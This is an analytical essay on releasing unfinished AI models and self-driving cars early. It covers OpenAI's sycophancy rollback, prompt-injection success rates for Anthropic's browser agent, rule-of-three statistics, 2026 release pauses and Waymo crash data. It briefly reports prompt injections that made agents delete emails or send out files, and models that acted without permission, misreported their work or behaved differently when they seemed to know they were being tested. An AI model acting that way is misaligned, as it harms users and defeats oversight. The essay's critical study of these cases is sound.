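OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an update that made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains a model by having it write responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model toward those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

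OpenAI tested the update in four ways:

1. Standard sets of questions covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good.
2. Safety tests looked mostly for help that the model might give to malicious users, and could block a launch. They also covered questions about suicide and health.
3. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy.
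4. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions. They seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy, although employees had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published principles discouraged sycophantic behavior. Testers were uneasy, but OpenAI launched because users approved, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test deserves more of the blame than it usually gets. It was a staged rollout with a comparison group, as engineers recommend, but it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery even though it is a defect. Doctors would make the same mistake if they tested an opioid by asking volunteers how pleasant it felt. Releasing a model to a small group first protects other users only if the company measures the harm in that group.

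OpenAI responded fairly quickly after the launch. Its staff watched usage for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had been available to all users for days. OpenAI had not announced it because the company expected the changes to be subtle.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let volunteers try certain models in an "alpha" phase, and to publish known limitations even for small updates. Its most important promise was to block a launch over bad behavior "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This policy would have stopped the April update if the company had taken the testers' doubts seriously enough. But OpenAI set no threshold for blocking a launch, and it still decides what counts as serious. It did keep the promise about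 testing. In August 2025, it published sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card, a safety report. The main new model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better.

### A small share of users is a lot of people

OpenAI acknowledged after the rollback that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. *Tech Brief* (2025), from Georgetown Law's technology institute, examined the company's conduct in response to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them spiraling.

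In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate of how many users might be at risk. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Altman had put the number of weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, so the number of people is

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million a week.

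If the share was the same in April, when ChatGPT had 500 million users, about 750,000 such people used it in the week of the sycophantic update. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people out of 800 million.

These figures don't mean that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many people plan suicide in any given year, and some of them would naturally talk to a chatbot. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates might change. But the figures do make a general disclaimer look inadequate. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes helps someone checking a date much more than it helps a person in crisis who wants the chatbot to agree with them.

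### Launching with a published failure rate

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave a much more specific warning in August 2025, when it was about to release a browser agent, software that can click, type and fill in forms for a user. The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent obeys them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fake message about email security got the agent to delete the user's emails without asking.

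*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic released the agent anyway, as a research preview for 1,000 subscribers. The company blocked the agent from some types of site, including financial services, and required it to ask permission before risky actions such as purchases.

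A published rate like this has advantages. Cautious people can decide that one in nine is too many and stay away. Outsiders can compare the rate with those of later versions, and Anthropic can't claim after an incident that nobody saw it coming. The label also came with a hard limit on access, which Tesla's beta no longer had by 2023.

But the rate is only one part of the risk. The expected number of successful attacks is

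users × attacks per user × success rate,

and Anthropic published only the success rate. Nobody knew how many attacks an ordinary user would encounter. If each of the 1,000 users met one, about 112 attacks would succeed. If one unlucky user met ten, and the attacks were independent of each other, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.888¹⁰, or about 70%. The rate also depends on which attacks Anthropic thought of, and real attackers can keep trying new ones. And it gives no indication of how bad a success would be, either for the user or for people whose private messages are in the user's inbox.

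Anthropic wanted the percentages "much closer to zero" before a wider release but did not set a target. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against a stronger simulated attacker, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. It opened the agent to everyone on its most expensive individual plans that month and to all paying subscribers in December. A staged rollout should work this way, but the number of successful attacks can rise even as the rate falls. If 100,000 users each face one attack, a 1% rate means 1,000 successful attacks, about nine times as many as in the first preview.

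### Newer previews of AI agents

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025 and labeled the browser's agent mode a preview. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". The statement was candid, but without a number for the risk, users could not tell whether Atlas was safer or more dangerous than Claude's agent.

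Anthropic was less careful with its next agent. In January 2026 it released Cowork, which works on files on a user's computer, as a research preview for people who are not programmers. The company warned that the agent could delete files and might be vulnerable to prompt injection. Two days later the security company PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. The attack used a weakness that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported to Anthropic in a related product. Because Anthropic knew about the defect, a general warning about an unfinished product doesn't excuse it.

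Anthropic's help pages told Cowork users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected that it was unfair to expect ordinary users to recognize such actions. Tesla drivers can more easily spot a mistake such as running a red light.

### Do people read the labels?

Hardly anyone reads the full terms. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child, and 98% failed to notice.

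People are more likely to see a short notice on the screen, but they may not take it in. In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He swore that he had been "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false", although ChatGPT's start screen warned of incorrect information. He had an obvious motive to plead ignorance, but he had also risked his professional reputation by filing the brief, which makes his claim easier to believe.

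A product's name may have more influence than its warnings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, telling them only the systems' names. In the results, published as *What's in a name?* (2019), 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Most respondents had never used the systems, so the survey measures first impressions.

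Experience doesn't fully correct them. In 2022 the same institute surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems whose makers told drivers to keep watching the road. Among Autopilot users, 42% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on some roads, and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The cars had different features and probably attracted different buyers, so the systems' names can't explain the whole gap.

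## Does releasing early teach enough to justify the harm?

AI developers usually defend releasing an unfinished system by arguing that nothing else would teach them as much. OpenAI has made this argument most fully. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that deployment taught its staff "far more than would have been possible through research alone". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) added that because the company could not anticipate every abuse or failure, it released its models to gradually larger groups. In 2025 OpenAI made iterative deployment a formal principle.

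The argument needs five premises:

1. Developers can't find some serious failures until the public uses the system.
2. Those failures will appear while the damage is still small, visible and reversible.
3. What the developer learns from one system will apply to the next.
4. The developer will act on what it learns, even when that is costly.
5. No less harmful method would provide the same knowledge.

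A company might learn a great deal from a harmful release and still have no excuse for it, because it would have learned the same things from a month of tests with paid volunteers.

### What testing can miss

It is true that testing misses some failures, and part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a system causes harm with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers use it n times without any harm. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

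(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 harmless test conversations, a developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than three conversations in 1,000 would cause harm, a calculation statisticians call the rule of three. To rule out a risk of one in a million with the same confidence, it would need three million harmless conversations. The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger were weak evidence of the shuttle's safety for the same reason.

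Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph. If the fleet killed one person, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety and that developers also need other methods, such as simulation.

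An AI developer can test much faster than a car company, because it can run millions of automated conversations without hurting anyone. The harder problem is making those conversations resemble real use. Before OpenAI opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside developers in 2020, it worried mostly about political disinformation and malicious code. It later also caught customers producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because past propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles, but it found in a pilot study that the limit barely affected how often people broke the rules.

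These lessons were real but modest. Email spam for miracle cures had existed for decades, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had anticipated some of the misuse and only underestimated how common it would be. GPT-3 was also in a private beta at first, and OpenAI explored longer texts with a small number of customers. GPT-3's early use is therefore good evidence that developers need real users, but weaker evidence that they need a public release.

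Some failures may appear only when many AI agents interact. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, explained that testing agents individually doesn't always predict how they will behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. A developer can run thousands of its own agents together in a closed environment, but it can't easily reproduce everyone else's. Baronchelli still advised slowing deployment until developers have dealt with such risks.

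### How many people get hurt before anyone notices

The damage from an undetected failure depends heavily on how many people have the product when it appears. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 100,000 each day. The company needs three cases to recognize a pattern, then seven days to find the cause and fix it. If r is the daily risk and N the number of users, the expected number of people harmed is

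3 + 7rN.

| Users | Harmed per day | Time until the third case | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 30 days | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 3 days | 10 |
| 1 million | 10 | 7 hours | 73 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 4 minutes | 7,003 |

The company would spare about 69 people by starting with 10,000 users instead of a million, but it would have to wait a month. An even smaller group would help very little, because the company still needs three victims before it notices anything. To do better, it would have to learn from milder incidents or near misses.

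With a million users, the company notices the problem within hours, and 70 of the 73 people are harmed while it works on a fix. If it suspended the product within a day, before it understood the cause, the total would fall to 13. Few companies like to suspend a popular product because of three unexplained reports, but in this example doing so would prevent more harm than any improvement in detection.

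The rule of three also limits how quickly a company should widen a rollout. Ten thousand people using a product for 30 days is 300,000 days of use. If none of them is harmed, the company can be fairly confident that the daily risk is below one in 100,000. But if it then expands to a million users, a risk that low could still harm up to ten people a day. In general, if nobody is harmed in one stage and the next involves ten times as much use, the company can't rule out harm to 30 people in the next stage.

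All of this assumes that the company recognizes each case for what it is. That is realistic for a car crash, but much less so for a chatbot that worsens mental illness, since some of its users would have become ill anyway. Suppose a product increases some common misfortune by a fraction f, and B cases would normally have occurred among its users. Random counts typically vary by about √B, so the extra fB cases stand out clearly only once they exceed about 2√B. That requires B to be at least 4/f², and the number of extra victims is then

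f × 4/f² = 4/f.

If the product doubles the normal rate of a harm, the company needs about four extra victims to detect the increase. If it raises the rate by 10%, the company needs 40, and for a 1% rise it needs 400. Releasing to fewer users doesn't reduce these numbers, but only makes them take longer to reach. These figures also assume that the company knows the normal rate exactly, and it needs more victims if it doesn't. Starting with a small group therefore works well against obvious harms but poorly against harms that look like ordinary bad luck.

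Whether a developer can reverse a release depends on how it released the model. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI offered its most capable models through its own services partly so it could monitor and respond to misuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that a developer can responsibly be much more aggressive with a model it can still switch off. But switching a model off doesn't help someone who has already died or undo the indirect effects of its launch. Mowshowitz pointed out that ChatGPT set off a surge of investment in language models, which OpenAI could not have reversed by closing the website.

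### Do the lessons apply to the next model?

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). Trager doubts that OpenAI's releases fit this pattern, because some of its new systems might differ greatly from anything it had released before. OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

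OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a jump. In September 2026 the company rated Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never released a model at that level, so it could not know from earlier releases how well its safeguards would hold. But progress had been gradual enough for OpenAI to suspect beforehand that Astra might reach it.

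People disagree about the lessons of GPT-2, a text generator made by OpenAI. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full model and published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2025, OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump.

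Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, rejected that account. He wrote on X that the launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared its lessons at each one. He added that none of the caution depended on expecting a jump. Brundage does not oppose learning from releases, as he was the first-named author of OpenAI's 2022 article on what deployment had taught it. He has an interest in defending a decision he helped to make, but the release dates support his version.

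The dispute affects how a developer treats precautions that turn out to have been unnecessary. GPT-2 did little harm, but nobody at OpenAI could have been sure of that in February 2019. Mowshowitz recalled that critics wanted the company to publish the full model immediately and irreversibly. Delaying for nine months was a fairly small sacrifice for finding out whether they were right. The lack of harm doesn't show that the precaution was useless, just as nine months without a crash doesn't show that seat belts are. If a developer takes every uneventful release as proof that it was too careful, it will relax a little each time, much as NASA did with its damaged seals.

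### Failures nobody can learn from

People can learn from a failure only if they can still act afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that AI's possible harms extend to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and after such a failure it would be too late to improve the next model.

Mowshowitz doubts one possible argument for early release, that small failures will give warning of large ones. He expects some safety methods to stop working just as failures become far more dangerous, because the same new abilities in more capable models would cause both problems. He may be wrong, but if he is right, a developer could have years of encouraging experience with weaker models and still be unprepared.

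Researchers have some evidence about the risk of releasing a new model, but the absence of a catastrophe so far adds very little to it. If each new model had a 1% chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster, a developer would still have an 82% chance of releasing 20 models safely (0.99^20), and it might well conclude from that record that its critics had been alarmists. By the rule of three, 20 safe releases rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 15% per release.

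Most products can't cause this kind of harm, and it would be silly to hold back an email assistant because of it. OpenAI has said that it might limit the most dangerous systems to trusted users or controlled settings. This policy is sensible, but adopting it means accepting that developers shouldn't try to learn about the worst failures by waiting for them to happen.

OpenAI has since moved further in that direction. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any training run that uses rewards to shape one of the most advanced models. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described the safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to foresee.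 Even so, the proposal differs considerably from the company's emphasis in 2025 on learning through use.

### If you saw it coming, what did you learn?

A company that defends an early harm as a lesson is in an awkward position whether or not it expected the failure. If it did, the first occurrence mostly confirmed what the company already knew, and somebody was seriously harmed in the process. If it didn't, nobody could have estimated how bad the failure would be or agreed to bear it.

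The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg gave Uber a reason to change its self-driving cars, but Uber should not have needed it to learn what to change. The company knew that its cars would encounter jaywalkers, and it had already planned some of the technical changes it made after the crash. It could have discovered that its software discarded an object's tracking history by examining its logs or by sending a dummy across a closed course.

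The best reply to this dilemma is that a company may know what kind of failure to expect without knowing how often it will happen, how severe it will be or what will cause it. Suppose engineers are certain that a product will sometimes harm people in a particular way, but think each user's daily risk is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in a million. If they let 10,000 people use the product for 30 days, they should expect 3 cases at the higher risk and 0.3 at the lower.

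| Cases in 30 days | Chance at the higher risk | Chance at the lower risk | What the engineers should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 74% | 94% sure that the risk is the lower one |
| Three | 22% | 0.3% | Over 98% sure that the risk is the higher one |

Organizations can learn a lot from a failure they fully expected, which is a good answer to the objection that such failures teach little. But they also learn a lot if nobody gets hurt, because their knowledge comes from watching 10,000 people use the product for a month. The injuries are harm done in the course of getting that knowledge.

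Organizations also learn less from each further injury. In the TGN1412 trial, the doctors would have learned most of what they needed to know from the first man's reaction, and the other five suffered for very little extra knowledge. If a company releases a product to a million people and harms 73 of them, it learns from the first three that something is wrong. A few of the others might help engineers find the cause. The company can't justify the rest as necessary for learning, because it would have learned as much by starting with a smaller group.

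A company can also limit harms it hasn't predicted by restricting how many people use the product and for how long. If 1,000 people use it for a week, it can't injure more than 1,000 users, whatever goes wrong. But this limit doesn't protect bystanders. An AI agent with access to one person's email can cause trouble for everyone in the address book, so the company also has to restrict what the agent can do.

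A company can best defend an early release as a way to learn if it can show a document, dated before the release, that lists what it didn't know and how the release would answer those questions. For the GPT-4o update, the obvious question would have been whether the model flattered people, which OpenAI could have tested before the launch.

### What developers did with their lessons in 2026

Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. OpenAI's early record was mixed. In 2022 it admitted it had been slow to deal with some misuse of GPT-3 for which it had no clear policy. But it kept a waiting list for access until it was more confident it could detect and respond to misuse, which is what a company should do if it wants to learn before expanding.

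OpenAI also found that safety work is sometimes good for business. Customers overwhelmingly preferred the InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions as part of its long-term safety research. Developers need little self-discipline to act on a lesson that attracts customers. The better test is whether they act on one that would lose them customers, and three decisions in 2026 provide some evidence.

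The first case became public in July. OpenAI had given some of its staff monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. The company then replayed a small set of earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

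OpenAI took the episode as further support for iterative deployment. It does support the claim that tests miss things, and the company acted on what it found. But OpenAI learned this from a limited group of employees, before any public release. If anything, this weakens the case for learning from the general public, because OpenAI found a serious problem by a less harmful method.

However, internal use can also harm people who aren't allowed to use the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes "a flood of incidents" in which OpenAI's agents targeted outside organizations, and complains that the company apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials about one of them. Internal testing is the safer method only if the developer can keep the model contained.

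In September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the explanation that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal. The model gave up less readily on difficult tasks, but it was less consistently honest with users about what it had done and more likely to proceed without asking permission. Jain described this as a trade-off, since a model that asks about everything is not much use.

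The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI's business. Jackson notes that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The cancellation is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI will sometimes act on a bad result even when doing so hurts its business.

The evidence is less encouraging about whether lessons carry over from one model to the next. In July OpenAI reported that it had reduced one model's tendency to act without permission, but by September another of its models had become worse at asking for permission. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had also just reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already released, took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That model often seemed to realize it was in a simulation, so its behavior in real use might differ. OpenAI seems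 to have been better at carrying over its knowledge of what to test for than the fix itself. Knowing what to test for is still valuable because it lets a developer hold back a bad model. But Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that if a developer trains a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem, the underlying cause may remain.

News emerged in November that Anthropic had paused general releases of its most advanced new models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the programs that detect dangerous requests, because they were not good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had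 also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

In all three cases, a developer found a serious shortcoming without first exposing the general public to it. A company that skips such checks can't say after an accident that it had no other way to learn. These cases don't prove that public release is never necessary, because problems caught early can't include failures that only millions of users would reveal.

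### Who decides whether to stop?

Most critics of the GPT-6.1 decision agreed with it but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Jackson called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for such decisions, because rivals have strong incentives to release whatever they have. Barez welcomed the cancellation but wanted independent oversight and some way for outsiders to see how OpenAI had reached its decision.

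Baronchelli found it peculiar that people were debating this, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. The comparison is fair for a defect the company already knows about, but less helpful for a failure nobody has found yet, which is the main subject of OpenAI's argument.

Altman's view of outside control has shifted. In 2023 he told a Senate hearing that he supported licensing for certain AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI promised to advocate international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop.

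In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation for the most advanced models. He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether the companies building it are "willing (or required)" to withhold it at signs of trouble. The words "or required" matter because competition may make a company unwilling. According to Johnson, Amodei also suggested that Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it by. A company in that position may learn exactly what is wrong with its model and release it anyway because a rival has released something worse.

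## Do lives saved later outweigh early deaths?

A company can defend an early release by arguing that it will save lives even if the company learns nothing from it. At the 2026 rate, more than 30,000 people a year die on US roads, nearly all of them in crashes involving human drivers. If a self-driving car kills fewer people per mile, each mile it drives in place of a human makes a death slightly less likely, and each year of delay means more deaths. Supporters of this argument expect the public to be too cautious, because deaths caused by the car are widely reported while the people it saves can't be identified.

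### RAND's case against waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known version of the argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Across 500 scenarios, they compared a policy that lets people buy self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some scenarios it led to over half a million more deaths.

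RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than humans | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

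A rough version of the model fits on one line. If D people a year would die without self-driving cars, the cars drive a share s of all miles, and they are safer than humans by a fraction q, then

lives saved per year = D × s × q.

About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Self-driving cars that were 10% safer than human drivers and drove 1% of all miles would have saved about 37 people a year. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of all miles would have saved about 27,000.

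If D stays constant and s and q rise linearly between RAND's dates, the early release saves 1.9 times as many lives as the late one, which matches RAND's result. But only about 7% of those lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still imperfect. Most of the extra lives are saved because people start replacing their old cars sooner.

This makes public trust about as important as the launch date. If a scandal right after the launch stopped sales for ten years, the cars would save about a third fewer lives by 2070, a difference of more than 350,000. If launching in 2025 instead of 2020 gave buyers enough confidence to adopt the cars over 30 years rather than 40, the delay would lead to almost no additional deaths. RAND assumed the 30-year pace for the late release.

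The model has no separate input for a backlash, but Kalra warned that an angry reaction to one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause more deaths than anything else. She thought the right time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

Users of the model also have to supply the other assumptions, including how quickly the cars improve and how much extra driving they cause. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) states that the model does not predict any of these. Extra driving matters a great deal when a car is only slightly safer, because driving about 11% more would cancel out a 10% improvement in safety. The agreement among the 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, since they all share one model's structure.

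RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said neither he nor those companies influenced the report. This is a conflict of interest, but anyone can check the report's arithmetic.

### "We say 'when'"

Kristen Korosec, TechCrunch's transportation editor, asked Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, about this trade-off at the TechCrunch Disrupt technology conference in October 2025. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* reports that Korosec asked her to imagine that self-driving cars reduced traffic deaths overall but a Waymo was involved in a fatal crash. Korosec asked whether the public would tolerate a death that a robot might have caused.

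"I think that society will," Mawakana said. She added that the challenge was making sure society holds companies to a high enough safety standard.

Her other famous line was about the days when something goes badly wrong, which she said Waymo worries about: "we don't say whether, we say when, and we plan for them." She was explaining that Waymo's cars would never be perfect and that the company still had to be open about their failures. *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* also reports her saying that the company doesn't think in terms of how many incidents are "allowable", and that it slows down and resets "all the time", for instance when its cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

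Mawakana also wanted other companies to publish their safety data, as Waymo does. Asked who else was making roads safer, she said she didn't know, because the others weren't telling anyone what was happening with their fleets (*Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says* (2025)). In her view, a company that hides its record has not done what it must to "earn the right to make the roads safer".

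She had sounded less confident in April 2021, just after she became co-chief executive. Two men had died in a Tesla in Texas, and local authorities said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. InsideEVs' *New Waymo Co-CEOs Fear Tesla May Harm Or Slow Autonomous Tech* reports that Mawakana told Forbes the industry would get no second chance to introduce this technology, because it depends on trust. "You have to do it right the first time," she said. In 2021 she feared that other companies' failures could ruin the technology, but by 2025 she expected it to survive a death caused by a Waymo car. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because doing it right need not mean that nobody ever dies. Waymo had built up a good safety record in between. It was also expanding quickly, so it had a reason to prepare the public for such a death.

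The reaction was mostly hostile. The Daily Dot reported that the admission "struck many as callous and out of touch". Amy Witherite, whose law firm represents injured people and so has an interest in the subject, found it "deeply disturbing" that a business would accept deaths for the sake of innovation (Witherite Law Group, *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*, 2025). Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready* called the remarks "strikingly mask-off utilitarian discourse" but said the logic was hard to fault if the cars were in fact safer.

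Witherite's criticism is a little unfair, because Mawakana was predicting what the public would accept, and Korosec had raised the subject. Still, Mawakana's answer doesn't distinguish between a death caused by a known defect and one that even a system without defects could not have prevented. And if no number of incidents is "allowable", it isn't clear what number would make Waymo stop.

By May 2026 she was basing her argument more directly on lives saved. "Safe enough isn't good enough," she told a Stanford audience (transcribed in McDowell, 2026). She said that because Waymo had cut serious-injury crashes 13-fold, the question was now whether "saving lives is urgent".

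### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

The evidence that Waymo's driverless cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers looks strong. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). These figures count every crash regardless of fault and include injuries to people outside Waymo's cars.

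| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because even a car that drives very safely can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

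Waymo has called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people avoided injuries. To get that number, Waymo raised the human crash figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. The correction is reasonable, but without it the advantage would shrink from 841 crashes to about 510. The serious-injury comparison doesn't use the correction, so it is more reliable.

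The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right group for judging what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The figures also exclude freeways and don't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts point out that the cars use only city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so a good record there may not carry over to other roads. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

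Researchers outside the company reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It compared them with about 222 billion human-driven miles in the same places and years, counting crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). In Austin, however, Waymo crashed more often than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin now show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a later period and a different type of crash.

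### Too few miles to count deaths

The argument is about lives, and Waymo is more cautious about deaths than its slogans suggest. It says it hasn't driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them. At the US rate for early 2026, human drivers would average about 2.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even a fleet with that death rate would have about a 6% chance of covering the distance without a death.

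Waymo offers some indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and reconstructing human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

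The hundreds of thousands of lives saved in RAND's scenarios are still a forecast. If deaths fell by the same 95% as serious injuries, Waymo had saved two or three lives by June 2026, after driving a total of less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year.

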